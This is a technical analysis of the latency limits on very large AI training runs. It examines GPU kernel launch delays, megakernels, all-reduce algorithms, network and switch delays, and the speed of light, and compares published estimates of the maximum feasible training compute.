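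Steinhardt also calculated how much utilization falls when multiplications are made faster. If each chip gets a block half as large in every dimension, it has an eighth of the arithmetic, runs at half the utilization, and finishes in a quarter of the time. Latency stops the time from falling below 1 to 2 microseconds, a floor that Steinhardt mentions but sets aside. The formula for the training ceiling would give 9e31 FLOP at 4.5 microseconds per multiplication and 8e32 FLOP at 1.5 microseconds. Both estimates are probably too optimistic for training on billions of chips, where results have to travel much further.

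A year after Epoch AI's first estimate of the latency wall, its *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, still lists latency as a possible bottleneck, alongside investment, data, power and chip production. The report gives no new figure for the latency wall and concludes that none of these bottlenecks would clearly stop growth before 2030. If its trend holds, the largest training run of 2030 will use about 1e29 FLOP, 1/200 of the 2e31 ceiling. At growth of four to five times a year, training runs would reach the ceiling three to four years later.

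The 2025 report does lower the ceiling in one respect, because it found that the length of frontier training runs seemed to have settled at around two months. In 2024 Epoch AI had expected runs to keep getting longer, perhaps tripling in length by 2030. For a two-month run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a ceiling of 1e31 FLOP. Epoch AI's own estimate falls from 6e31, which assumed a nine-month run, to about 6e30.

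Recent engineering work also casts some doubt on the view, shared by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph and Epoch AI, that latency is negligible in today's runs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes training the language model Apertus on a Swiss supercomputer. The software made many small exchanges between chips, each with a fixed delay, and their combined delay hurt scaling at large numbers of chips even where bandwidth was sufficient. Better software can combine or avoid some of these exchanges, so this problem is different from the latency wall.

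The published estimates rest on the following inputs. The time per layer covers one forward and one backward pass.

| Estimate | Batch (tokens) | Length of run | Layers | Time per layer (microseconds) | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2024, delays within servers | 60 million | 9 months | about 900 | 110 to 120 | 6e31 |
| Epoch AI, August 2024, delays between servers | 60 million | 9 months | about 670 | 400 | 7e30 |
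| Epoch AI, August 2024, range with fixed batch | 60 million | 2 to 9 months | grow with model size | at least 270 to 400 | 2e30 to 2e32 |
| Epoch AI, August 2024, range with growing batch | grows as N^(1/3) | 2 to 9 months | grow with model size | at least 290 to 440 | 3e30 to 1e32 |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, main estimate | 4 million | 3 months | 100 | 36 | 2e31 |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, fast batch growth | grows as C^0.33 | 3 months | grow as N^0.27 | 36 | 3e36 |
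| Epoch AI, shorter account | 4 million | 3 months | 120 | 36 | 2e31 |
| Epoch AI, shorter account, growing batch | grows as N^(1/3) | 3 months | grow as N^0.27 | 36 | 7e31 |

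## The shortest time a matrix multiplication takes on one chip

About half of the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for each matrix multiplication is delay inside a single chip. They measured this delay on an A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, using cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix arithmetic. However small the matrices were, a multiplication took at least about 4.5 microseconds, and hardly any of that time was spent on arithmetic.

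### From launch to write-back

The A100 and H100 are graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU runs programs called kernels, and in ordinary software each matrix multiplication is a separate kernel that the server's central processor (CPU) must launch. According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), an H100 contains 132 small processors. Each has a few hundred kilobytes of its own memory and four tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. All 132 share a cache of tens of megabytes and a much larger main memory.

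A multiplication goes through these steps:

1. The CPU launches the kernel, and each processor on the GPU receives a block of the output matrix to calculate.
2. Pieces of the two input matrices move from main memory into the shared cache, and from there into each processor's own memory.
3. The pieces move on into registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic circuits.
4. The tensor cores multiply the pieces and add the results to running totals.
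5. When a processor has worked through all its pieces, it writes the totals back to main memory.
6. The kernel ends when the slowest processor has finished. Normally, a kernel that needs the result can start only then.

In a large multiplication, steps 2 to 4 overlap. The chip fetches the next pieces while the tensor cores work on the current ones, so moving data adds little time. A tiny multiplication has only one set of pieces, so the tensor cores can't start until it arrives, and fetching one number from main memory takes about as long as fetching a thousand. Launch and teardown don't get shorter for a tiny multiplication either.

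Arithmetic also has a minimum time, but it is very short. A tensor-core instruction on the H100 always handles 64 rows, so using fewer rows doesn't make it faster. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that one instruction takes 32 to 128 clock cycles on chips of the H100's generation, depending on the width of the block. At nearly 2 billion cycles per second, that is less than a tenth of a microsecond.

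Kernel launch and teardown seem to take up most of the minimum time. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (2025) timed a kernel that does nothing and found that it took 2.26 microseconds to launch and 1.44 to run on an A100. If those numbers carry over to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's test, this overhead accounts for 3.7 of the 4.5 microseconds and leaves 0.8 for data movement and arithmetic. *A Performance Model for Warp Specialization Kernels* (2025) similarly found a start-up delay of 0.77 microseconds for copying data in a matrix-multiplication kernel.

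### How large a multiplication has to be before the floor stops mattering

Above a certain size, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's multiplications took longer than 4.5 microseconds. At first the time grew in proportion to the matrices' dimensions, probably because there were too few output blocks to occupy the whole chip. Larger matrices could therefore use more processors at once, so the time grew only with the sequence of additions needed for each output number. Once the whole chip was busy, the time grew in proportion to the cube of the dimensions, as the amount of arithmetic does.

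*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the A100's peak rate as 312 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the chip could multiply two square matrices with about 890 rows each in 4.5 microseconds.

Chips in training runs multiply much larger matrices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a chip in the Falcon-180B run typically multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 matrix by a 6,144 × 2,048 matrix. At full utilization, this takes an A100 about 1 millisecond, or about 220 times the minimum time.

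If latency stays the same, a faster chip reaches the minimum time at a larger matrix size. On an H100, 4.5 microseconds would be enough to multiply two square matrices with 1,300 rows each.

### Newer chips

Epoch AI says that latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant hardware measure since Nvidia released the V100 in 2017, but gives no data for this. The change from the A100 to the H100 fits the claim well. Peak arithmetic speed rose 3.2-fold and memory bandwidth 1.7-fold, while the launch time of an empty kernel rose 5%, to 2.37 microseconds, and its running time fell 14%, to 1.24 microseconds. On the GH200, which pairs a GPU of the same generation as the H100 with Nvidia's own CPU, launch and running time totaled 3.9 microseconds, more than on the A100.

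Part of the launch delay depends on the CPU. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured the time from the CPU's launch command to the start of an empty kernel as about 4.7 microseconds on a server with an H100 and 4.5 on one with an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Multiplications from cuBLAS took 1.7 to 1.9 microseconds longer to start. In total, the CPU spent 10 to 29% less time preparing and launching kernels on the H200 server, although that server's GPU ran at a lower clock speed. *TaxBreak* attributes the difference to the server's faster CPU.

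A GPU doesn't always have to wait for these launches, because the CPU can queue kernels in advance. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran the small language model GPT-2 on an H200, the CPU needed about 5 milliseconds per pass whether the model processed one text or 16, while the GPU's own work rose from 1.7 to 15.4 milliseconds. The CPU could stay ahead with 16 texts, but the GPU was often idle with one. Training at the latency wall would be like the run with one text, since each chip would have only a few microseconds of work per multiplication.

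Even when the CPU queues kernels well in advance, a gap remains on the GPU between the end of one kernel and the start of the next. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles!*, measured a gap of 2.1 microseconds on an H100. With CUDA graphs, an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of kernels and replays it as a unit, the gap was 1.3 microseconds. For the newer B200, *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses a gap of 0.8 microseconds, based on measurements by Cheng and colleagues, also with CUDA graphs.

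If the last two figures are comparable, the gap shrank by a factor of 1.6 between the H100 and the B200. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran found a similar speedup in training, with a B200 training a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1.55 times as fast as an H200. They also found that the B200 finishes a single tensor-core instruction in about 11 cycles, 3 to 11 times faster than the older generation. Epoch AI's claim therefore looks right for the step from the A100 to the H100 but doubtful for the step to the B200. None of these measurements include the V100.

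Launch delays vary widely on other companies' chips. *Evaluating Application Characteristics for GPU Portability Layer Selection* (2026) reports delays from a few microseconds to many tens, with AMD's GPUs generally taking much longer than Nvidia's. *Dalek* (2025) measured 35 to 90 microseconds on several Intel GPUs and about 5 on an Nvidia gaming card. Amazon's Trainium3 may have an advantage with small pieces of data because, according to *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026), it reaches its full memory bandwidth with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do.

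### Launching kernels faster, or launching fewer

Most attempts to reduce these delays have been for inference, which means running a trained model. A model generating text for a single user processes one token at a time, so its multiplications are small and the delays between them make up a large part of the total time.

CUDA graphs are the simplest remedy. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), they cut the time per token of a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds. They saved only 3% on the L4, a much slower GPU, because each kernel ran for about 200 microseconds, longer than the roughly 30 microseconds the CPU took to launch it. On the H100, launching a kernel also took about 30 microseconds, but the kernel ran for only about 10. A graph usually needs fixed matrix sizes, which is awkward for mixture-of-experts models because the number of tokens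 per expert keeps changing.

Mixture-of-experts models also launch far more kernels than dense models. Vellaisamy and colleagues counted 9,305 launches per token for OLMoE without CUDA graphs, compared with 848 for a dense model that uses a similar number of parameters per token. At 4.7 microseconds each, OLMoE's launches alone take 44 milliseconds per token.

Engineers can also fuse several operations into one kernel. FlashAttention-2, which fuses the steps of attention, reduced the number of launches by 7 to 19% in Vellaisamy and colleagues' tests. It cut the total time by as much as 69%, mostly because intermediate results no longer had to be written to main memory and read back. In *ThunderMLA*, Spector, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fused the whole attention calculation of DeepSeek's models for inference and made it 20 to 35% faster than DeepSeek's own kernel.

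Fusion of this kind does not raise the calculated ceiling, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph already count only two matrix multiplications per layer and assume that the small operations between them add no time. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues count seven kernel launches per layer when standard software runs Llama-1B, a small model from Meta. Fusing those kernels brings real software closer to the assumption.

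### One kernel for the whole model

A megakernel goes further and fuses the entire forward pass. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues at Stanford's Hazy Research group built one for Llama-1B. Each processor on the GPU works through its own list of small tasks, which the CPU prepares in advance. Counters in main memory record which tasks have finished, and a processor checks the relevant counter before it starts a task that needs earlier results.

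A megakernel removes the wait at the end of each kernel. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) gives the example of an operation with 200 equal tasks on a GPU with 132 processors. The first 132 tasks run together, then the other 68 run while 64 processors do nothing. In a megakernel, those 64 can start on any later task whose inputs are ready. They can also load weights for a later multiplication early, since the weights don't depend on earlier results. Loading weights early would work in training too, at least within a step.

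On an H100, Hazy Research's megakernel ran almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM and over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang, two widely used inference programs. Cohere's megakernel generated 292 tokens per second from a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, compared with 185 for vLLM. Hazy Research's *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025) describes a megakernel that spans several GPUs and sends results between them. The processors can do other work during these transfers, but a multiplication that needs the results can't start until they arrive.

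The gains are smaller when measured against the 4.5-microsecond floor. On a B200, Llama-1B's forward pass took about 600 microseconds and contained roughly 100 operations that had to run in order. Each operation had to check a counter, load its inputs, store its results and update another counter. At about 0.5 microseconds per memory access, these four steps should take 2 microseconds, but they took 2.5. Synchronization and setup added another 1.2, so a megakernel still spent about 3.7 microseconds per operation on work other than loading weights and doing arithmetic.

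All these megakernels perform inference only. Cohere points out that one kernel per operation works well in training, where each kernel has plenty of arithmetic to do. Developers therefore have little reason to build a training megakernel now, but that would change near the latency wall.

### Keeping data on the chip

Another option is to keep the weights in the small, fast memories inside the chip. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures imply that one H100 can hold about 60 million 16-bit numbers this way. The 440-trillion-parameter model at the ceiling would need about 14 million H100s to hold its weights and gradients, and the calculated cluster has nearly 3 billion. This is still a theoretical proposal for training.

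It would save a lot of memory bandwidth but probably little latency. In Hazy Research's B200 test, waiting for weights took only 30 of the 600 microseconds, because the megakernel loaded most of them early. Passing activations from one operation to the next can't start early, and it took 250 microseconds.

Each processor in the B200 has 256 kilobytes of extra memory, which can hold the result of one multiplication until the next one uses it. If the same processor does both multiplications, the result doesn't have to go through main memory. But when many processors share a large matrix, each has to get results from the others.

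Specialized chips shorten these trips. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and spreads the memory among its cores, so data can pass directly between neighbouring cores. The chips of Groq, a company whose chip team Nvidia took over, also keep weights in on-chip memory and follow a schedule fixed in advance. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, counts both among the few designs in real use and notes that OpenAI runs inference on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras has also trained models on its wafers, but that doesn't show how short a training step could become. A model at the ceiling would have to be spread over many wafers, so the delay between wafers would matter too.

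### What a tenfold cut would do

The chip's delay of several microseconds is far longer than the speed of light requires. Light would cross an H100, which is about 3 centimetres wide, in a tenth of a nanosecond. Signals travel through the chip's wires much more slowly than light, but memory access, which takes hundreds of nanoseconds, is a larger source of delay.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider a tenfold cut in the whole 9 microseconds, to 0.9 microseconds, which they call a generous lower bound for anything like present technology. That is only a few times the delay of reading main memory, and it would have to include an exchange between servers. The megakernel results suggest that even 0.9 microseconds is optimistic for GPUs, because four memory accesses at 0.5 microseconds each take 2 microseconds.

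The maximum training compute is inversely proportional to the square of the delay. Improving only the chip has a limited effect because the network's delay remains. The table assumes that the chip and the network each contribute 4.5 microseconds to the delay today.

| Chip's part (microseconds) | Network's part (microseconds) | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5, as on the A100 | 4.5 | 2.3e31 |
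| 3.7, as in the B200 megakernel | 4.5 | 2.8e31 |
| 2, four memory accesses | 4.5 | 4.4e31 |
| 0.45, a tenfold cut | 4.5 | 7.6e31 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 9.2e31 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.3e33 |

Eliminating the chip's delay would raise the ceiling on training compute only fourfold. Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that the chip accounts for a third of the total delay, and that cutting the chip's share tenfold would raise the ceiling from 6e31 to about 1e32 FLOP.

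Cutting both parts tenfold would raise the ceiling a hundredfold. To reach that ceiling, a developer would need nearly 300 billion H100s running at peak rate and about 88 quadrillion tokens, more than four times the top of Epoch AI's range for the data available by 2030.

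## The delay when chips exchange results

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, roughly half of it for chips to combine their results over the network. The network allowance is optimistic, because with Nvidia's standard communication software the exchange takes about 9 microseconds among a few chips in one server and about 50 among chips in 16 servers. If each multiplication and its exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 9, their formula would give a ceiling of 6e29 FLOP instead of 2e31. Better networks could reverse much of this reduction, but not over long distances.

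### Why a split layer needs an all-reduce

Each number in a layer's output is a sum of products, with one product for every input number. Suppose a layer has 8,192 inputs and eight chips take 1,024 each. Each chip can then add up only an eighth of the products in each sum. The next multiplication needs complete sums, so the chips must first add their partial sums together in an all-reduce.

Engineers can avoid half of these exchanges by splitting alternate matrices in different directions. If each chip calculates some of the first matrix's outputs from all of the inputs, those outputs are complete. The chip can then use them as the inputs for its share of the second matrix, so the chips only have to exchange results after the second multiplication.

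Cutting each matrix in only one direction across thousands of chips produces very thin slices and a lot of data to exchange. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore expect very large runs to cut each matrix in both directions (two-dimensional tensor parallelism). Every multiplication then ends in an all-reduce, which doubles the network delay per layer. If cuts in one direction were enough for a run at the ceiling, the average network delay per multiplication would fall from 4.5 to 2.25 microseconds, and the ceiling would rise from 2.3e31 to 4.1e31 FLOP.

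### Rings, trees and meshes

An all-reduce among n chips takes at least 2(n − 1) messages if each message carries one running total. The first n − 1 combine all the parts on one chip, and every other chip then needs at least one more message to learn the total. The delay depends on how many of these messages must be sent one after another.

In a ring, each chip sends only to its right-hand neighbour. With four chips, each chip splits its partial results into four segments. In the first step, each chip sends one segment to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that segment. After three steps, each chip holds the finished total for one segment, and three more steps carry the finished segments around the ring. With n chips, there are 2(n − 1) steps.

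In a tree, the chips at the bottom send their partial results to a parent, which adds its own and sends the sum further up. The chip at the top completes the total, which is then sent back down. With 16 chips, this takes four steps up and four down.

NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, has included a tree algorithm since version 2.4, according to *Snoopie* (2026), a paper on a tool for visualizing traffic between chips. NCCL builds two trees and sends half the data through each, so that chips at the bottom of one tree can pass data on in the other. This uses the bandwidth better but doesn't reduce the number of steps. Inside a server, the tree is a simple chain of chips.

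Recursive doubling needs half as many steps as a tree. Each chip first swaps results with its neighbour, then with a chip two places away, then four, then eight. Each swap doubles the number of contributions in a chip's sum, and all chips reach the total at the same time, so the total doesn't have to be sent back down as it does in a tree.

In a direct mesh, every participant has a link to every other. They all send their partial results at once, and each adds up what it receives. This takes one step for any number of participants, but the number of links grows from 120 for 16 participants to 8.4 million for 4,096. Each participant also receives a full set of partial results from each of the others, which takes far more bandwidth.

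| Participants | Steps in a ring | Steps in a tree | Steps with recursive doubling | Steps in a direct mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 256 | 510 | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 8,190 | 24 | 12 | 1 |

Rings remain useful for large messages because they keep every link busy. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 16 servers and found the ring faster for large messages and the tree faster for small ones. Near the latency wall, each chip has little data to send, so the number of steps in the exchange matters more.

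Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the delay of an exchange doesn't grow with the number of chips, and they give the mesh as an example. Even so, their 4.5 microseconds is less than half the 10 microseconds they cite for an all-reduce among the eight chips of a single server.

### Epoch AI's formula

Epoch AI took its network delays from constants in NCCL's source code. Starting an all-reduce takes 6.8 microseconds. Each hop over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in a server, adds 0.6 microseconds. Each tree step over InfiniBand, a common network between servers, adds 5 microseconds.

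In an eight-chip server with matrices cut in both directions, only two or three chips take part in each exchange. With three chips in a chain, the results make two hops in each direction:

6.8 + 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 9.2 microseconds.

Adding the 4.5 microseconds for the multiplication gives 13.7 microseconds, which Epoch AI uses to calculate its figure of 110 microseconds per layer. By the same arithmetic, an exchange among all eight chips would take 15.2 microseconds, raising the time per layer to about 158 microseconds.

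For larger groups, the main text of the report gives the time for a multiplication and its all-reduce as

t = 7.4 + 2 × (0.6 × N + 5 × log₂M) microseconds,

where N is the number of participating chips per server and M the number of servers. Epoch AI applies this to 2,000 chips that share each matrix in a grid of about 45 by 45. An all-reduce runs along one row or column, so it involves 45 chips. On average 2.75 of them are in the same server, which makes 16 servers. The result is 7.4 + 3.3 + 40, or about 50 microseconds per multiplication and 400 per layer.

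A footnote derives the formula differently, adding the 4.5 microseconds for the multiplication to the 6.8 for starting the exchange. This gives 11.3 microseconds, whereas the main text gives 7.4. The 7.4 equals the time to start the exchange plus the time for one NVLink hop, so the main text seems to leave out the multiplication, although it says the formula includes it.

The footnote has an error too, because it puts N under the logarithm where the number of servers belongs. Read literally, with three chips per server, it would give 31 microseconds however many servers took part. With M under the logarithm, the footnote's constants give

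11.3 + 2 × (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 5) = 54.9 microseconds,

or about 440 per layer.

Using 50 microseconds instead of 55 hardly changes the ceiling on training compute. With Epoch AI's batch size, run length and depth curve, 50 microseconds gives about 8e30 FLOP and 55 gives 7e30. Epoch AI published 7e30, so its calculation may well have used the right constants. It matters more that 40 of the 55 microseconds come from the eight steps between servers.

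### Newer measurements

The delay at each hop depends on how the receiving chip detects that its data has arrived. Hu and colleagues describe three protocols in NCCL. The protocol for large messages sends big chunks and makes the receiver wait for a whole chunk, which takes about 6 microseconds per hop. A low-latency protocol attaches a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, so the receiver can use each piece as soon as it arrives. This cuts the delay to about 1 microsecond but reaches only 25 to 50% of peak bandwidth. A third protocol, with 8 bytes of flag for every 120 bytes of data, takes about 2 microseconds and can reach 95% of peak bandwidth, but it works only on some hardware.

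If every step between servers took 1 microsecond instead of 5, Epoch AI's 16-server case would fall from 55 to 23 microseconds. That estimate is probably too low, because Hu and colleagues give one number for hops inside and between servers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), which describes the hardware behind a large Chinese model, reports that sending 64 bytes over InfiniBand takes 2.8 to 3.7 microseconds. At that speed, the 16-server case takes 37 to 45 microseconds. Sending 64 bytes over NVLink takes 3.33 microseconds, so NVLink's advantage over InfiniBand is more in bandwidth than in the delay for tiny messages.

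Epoch AI warned that its estimate would be too optimistic if NCCL handled medium-sized messages more slowly than reported. In *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, Singhania, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that NCCL took 1.5 to 2 times as long as the communication library that came with their supercomputer for messages of 0.5 to 1 megabyte between servers, which is some reason for concern.

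They then wrote their own all-reduce. Chips in the same server first add up their results, and each keeps one part of the sum. Chips in corresponding positions on different servers combine these parts by recursive doubling. Each server's chips then share the finished parts. For messages of 256 kilobytes to 2 megabytes, their all-reduce was up to 1.9 times as fast as NCCL on one supercomputer and up to 3.6 times as fast on another, which used InfiniBand. NCCL 2.28.9 performed about the same as 2.27.3, the version they had tested first.

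Their inference tests also show that adding chips stops helping when exchanges take up too much of the time. With tensor parallelism, a 70-billion-parameter model answered a batch of prompts faster on eight chips than on four, but beyond 16 chips it got no faster and sometimes got slower. When the model generated long texts, going from eight to 16 chips reduced the time spent on arithmetic, but communication took 1.6 times as long.

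### Very large clusters

Epoch AI's formula uses the same delay of 5 microseconds for every step between servers, but in a large cluster, messages travel further and pass through more switches. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network on which Meta trained its Llama 4 models. The delay between racks is 7 times as long as between chips in the same rack. It is 15 times as long between zones of a data centre and 30 times as long between buildings.

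A tree with two steps inside a rack, one between racks and one between zones would therefore take six times as long as a four-step tree that stayed inside the rack (1 + 1 + 7 + 15 = 24 units of delay instead of 4). Engineers can avoid most of this extra delay by placing chips close together if they exchange results often, as Meta's scheduler does. Tensor parallelism can then stay local, and only the exchange of gradients at the end of a training step has to cross the whole cluster.

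Meta also replaced much of NCCL with its own version, NCCLX. Standard NCCL copies data into an intermediate buffer on both sides and waits for clear-to-send messages from the receiver, which is slow over long distances. NCCLX sends data straight from its source to its destination after a single message from the receiver. It also uses recursive doubling and similar methods where NCCL offered only rings until version 2.23. For gradient sums between buildings, Meta kept the ring, because those messages are large and a ring puts less traffic on the network at once.

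NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%. That figure includes gains from higher bandwidth and better use of the chips, so it doesn't measure how much NCCLX shortened a single small exchange.

### Sending tokens to experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results travel back. Each layer therefore needs at least two messages, one after the other, in both the forward and backward passes. At DeepSeek's InfiniBand delays, two messages take a total of 5.6 to 7.4 microseconds, much less than two all-reduces over 16 servers.

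Real exchanges take longer. As Si and colleagues explain, the CPU prepares the messages one after another, which can take more time than sending the data. The CPU must also either wait until the model has assigned tokens to experts before queuing the exchange, or queue it earlier and have the chips send enough padding for the worst case. Meta's NCCLX lets the exchange read the actual sizes from the GPU's memory just before it starts. With NCCLX, Llama 4 Maverick generated text with 15 to 80% less delay.

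DeepSeek's model sends each token to eight of 256 experts, which are spread over eight servers, but it limits each token to at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once per server, then travels over NVLink to the chips that hold its experts. This halves the worst-case InfiniBand traffic but adds a second hop and its delay.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* also says that DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training because its chips had limited NVLink bandwidth. A model at the latency wall could not avoid it. Even with 64 experts per layer, each matrix in an expert would have about 34 billion entries, and an H100 would need 69 microseconds to process one token through it. Several chips would have to share each expert, so the model would need all-reduces in addition to the routing.

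### What better networks could achieve

The table shows the effect of several remedies on Epoch AI's example of 2,000 chips per matrix, calculated with the footnote's constants. The last two columns give the resulting ceiling with Epoch AI's inputs (60 million tokens per batch, nine months) and with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's (4 million tokens, three months, 100 layers).

| Network | Multiplication and exchange (microseconds) | Ceiling with Epoch AI's inputs (FLOP) | Ceiling with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's inputs (FLOP) |
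|---|---|---|---|
| Servers of 8 chips, tree | 55 | 7e30 | 6e29 |
| Racks of 72 chips, tree | 45 | 9e30 | 9e29 |
| Servers of 8 chips, recursive doubling | 35 | 1.4e31 | 1.5e30 |
| Servers of 8 chips, reduction inside switches | 27 | 2e31 | 3e30 |
| Servers of 8 chips, direct mesh between servers | 20 | 3e31 | 5e30 |
| One fast network for all 2,000 chips, direct exchange | 12.5 | 7e31 | 1.2e31 |

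Nvidia already sells racks that join 72 chips through NVLink. Each rack can hold a block of about 8.5 by 8.5 chips from the 45-by-45 grid, so each row or column spans five or six racks instead of 16 servers. That saves less than half of the tree's steps, and the chain inside each rack becomes longer. If NCCL ran a chain through 45 chips in a single fast network, the total delay would be 65 microseconds, more than with small servers. A larger fast network therefore helps much more if its chips exchange results directly through the switches.

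Switches can also add up the chips' partial results. With Nvidia's SHARP technology, each chip sends its partial results into the network once and receives the total once. This roughly halves the data each chip has to handle, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. In the NCCL version that Hu and colleagues studied, SHARP worked only with the slow protocol, at about 6 microseconds per hop. One hop in and one hop out would take about 12 microseconds, compared with 40 for the tree between servers. The table uses this rough figure, which leaves out the time inside the switches.

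Google connects its TPU chips in a torus, a grid in which each chip links only to its neighbours and the edges wrap around. In a torus of 4 × 4 × 4 chips, the farthest chip is six hops away, so collecting results at one chip and sending them back takes 12 hops, the same as the number of steps in a tree of 64 chips. With 16 × 16 × 16 chips, it takes 48 hops, compared with 24 steps in a tree and 8,190 in a ring. The delay grows with the cube root of the number of chips, so a torus suits small groups better than very large ones, though its hops don't pass through a switch.

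Ordinary switches add delay because they must read each packet before forwarding it. Epoch AI estimates this delay at about 500 nanoseconds for a modern Ethernet switch. A message that travels up and down through three layers of switches passes through five switches, which adds about 2.5 microseconds. Optical circuit switches avoid nearly all of this delay because they redirect the light without reading it. They are slow to change their connections, but this matters less in training than in other networks because training repeats the same exchanges in every layer of the model.

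Co-packaged optics moves the parts that convert electrical signals into light next to the switch chip. This mainly saves power and allows more bandwidth. Even if it cut a tenth of a microsecond from each of the tree's eight steps, the total would fall by less than one microsecond out of 55. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* recommends a related change at the other end of the cable, putting the network interface in the same package as the computing chip.

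In the best case in the table, starting the exchange and doing the multiplication take 11.3 of the 12.5 microseconds, so faster links could hardly reduce the total. The next gain would have to come from software that sends results from inside a running kernel, as some megakernels for inference already do.

### The speed of light

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 metres per microsecond, so it crosses a 100-metre hall in half a microsecond. In the 4.5 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for the network, a signal could cover 900 metres, so distance is not yet the main problem inside a building. That would change if engineers cut all delays tenfold. The network's share would then be 0.45 microseconds, enough for a signal to cover 90 metres of fibre, or to reach a central point 45 metres away and return.

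A cluster at the ceiling could not fit in one building. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs 1,700 watts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Three billion of them would draw about 5 terawatts, over four times the capacity of all power stations in the United States. More efficient chips would reduce this, but a developer would probably still have to use many sites. It could give each site its own copy of the model, which would keep the exchanges within layers local, but the sites would then have to add up their gradients once per step.

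Epoch AI calculated how long that single exchange would take if an 11,000-kilometre fibre ring connected the main data centre regions of the United States. One trip around the ring takes 55 milliseconds. The gradients go around once to be added up and once more to reach every site, so the exchange takes 110 milliseconds. Epoch AI ignores the delay from switches because it is so small. A 300-day run then has time for about 240 million steps, and at 60 million tokens per step it can process 1.4e16 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the run would use about 6e31 FLOP.

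Epoch AI concludes that distance is unlikely to be the most important limit, but this conclusion depends heavily on the batch size and the length of the run. With batches of 4 million tokens and a three-month run, the same ring would allow only 72 million steps and about 2.5e28 FLOP, an eighth of the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI, in the same report, expects to be feasible by 2030.

The calculation also leaves out the time for the forward and backward passes. This time adds to the communication delay because the backward pass ends at the first layer and the next forward pass starts there, so the chips must finish exchanging that layer's gradients between the two passes. At Epoch AI's 120 microseconds per layer, adding 110 milliseconds to each step lowers the ceiling for a nine-month training run from 6e31 to about 1.5e31 FLOP.

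A developer could shorten the longest trip to 5,500 kilometres, which takes 27.5 milliseconds, by having each site send its gradients both ways around the ring to all the others, but the cables would have to carry much more data. Hollow fibres, in which light travels through air at nearly its full speed, would cut the delay by about a third. Exchanging gradients less often than once per step would help more, but it changes how the model learns.

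The problem is smaller for sites in the same region. On a 200-kilometre ring, the exchange takes 2 milliseconds. Adding that to the 3.6-millisecond step in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculation lowers their ceiling on training compute from 2.3e31 to just under 1e31 FLOP.

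## Why efficiency falls long before the ceiling

A developer could reach the ceiling of 2e31 FLOP only by leaving many chips idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, H100s in a three-month run would start to lose efficiency at about 2e28 FLOP, a thousandth of the ceiling. They define this threshold as the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The main cause of the loss is limited bandwidth, which makes chips wait for data from their own memory or from other chips.

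A run of 2e28 FLOP would train a dense model with around 15 trillion parameters. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the largest runs to reach this compute threshold in about three years. But the threshold was 400 times the compute of the largest known run, and at growth of four to five times a year, reaching it would take closer to four years.

### When a chip waits for its own memory

At 8-bit precision, an H100 can do about 1e15 multiply-accumulates (MAC) per second, and its main memory can move 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The chip can therefore do about 299 MAC in the time it takes to move one byte. If a matrix multiplication does fewer MAC than this per byte moved (its arithmetic intensity), the arithmetic circuits have to wait for data.

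Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × K × N MAC. If the chip reads each input once and writes the result once, it moves MK + KN + MN bytes. Arithmetic and data movement take equally long when

1/M + 1/N + 1/K = 1/299.

For square matrices this gives sides of about 896, and the arithmetic and the data movement each take about 0.7 microseconds. With sides half as long, the arithmetic takes an eighth of the time but the data movement takes a quarter, so the chip can reach at most half its peak rate. The limit is the same at 16-bit precision, because the H100 does half as many MACs and moves half as many numbers per second.

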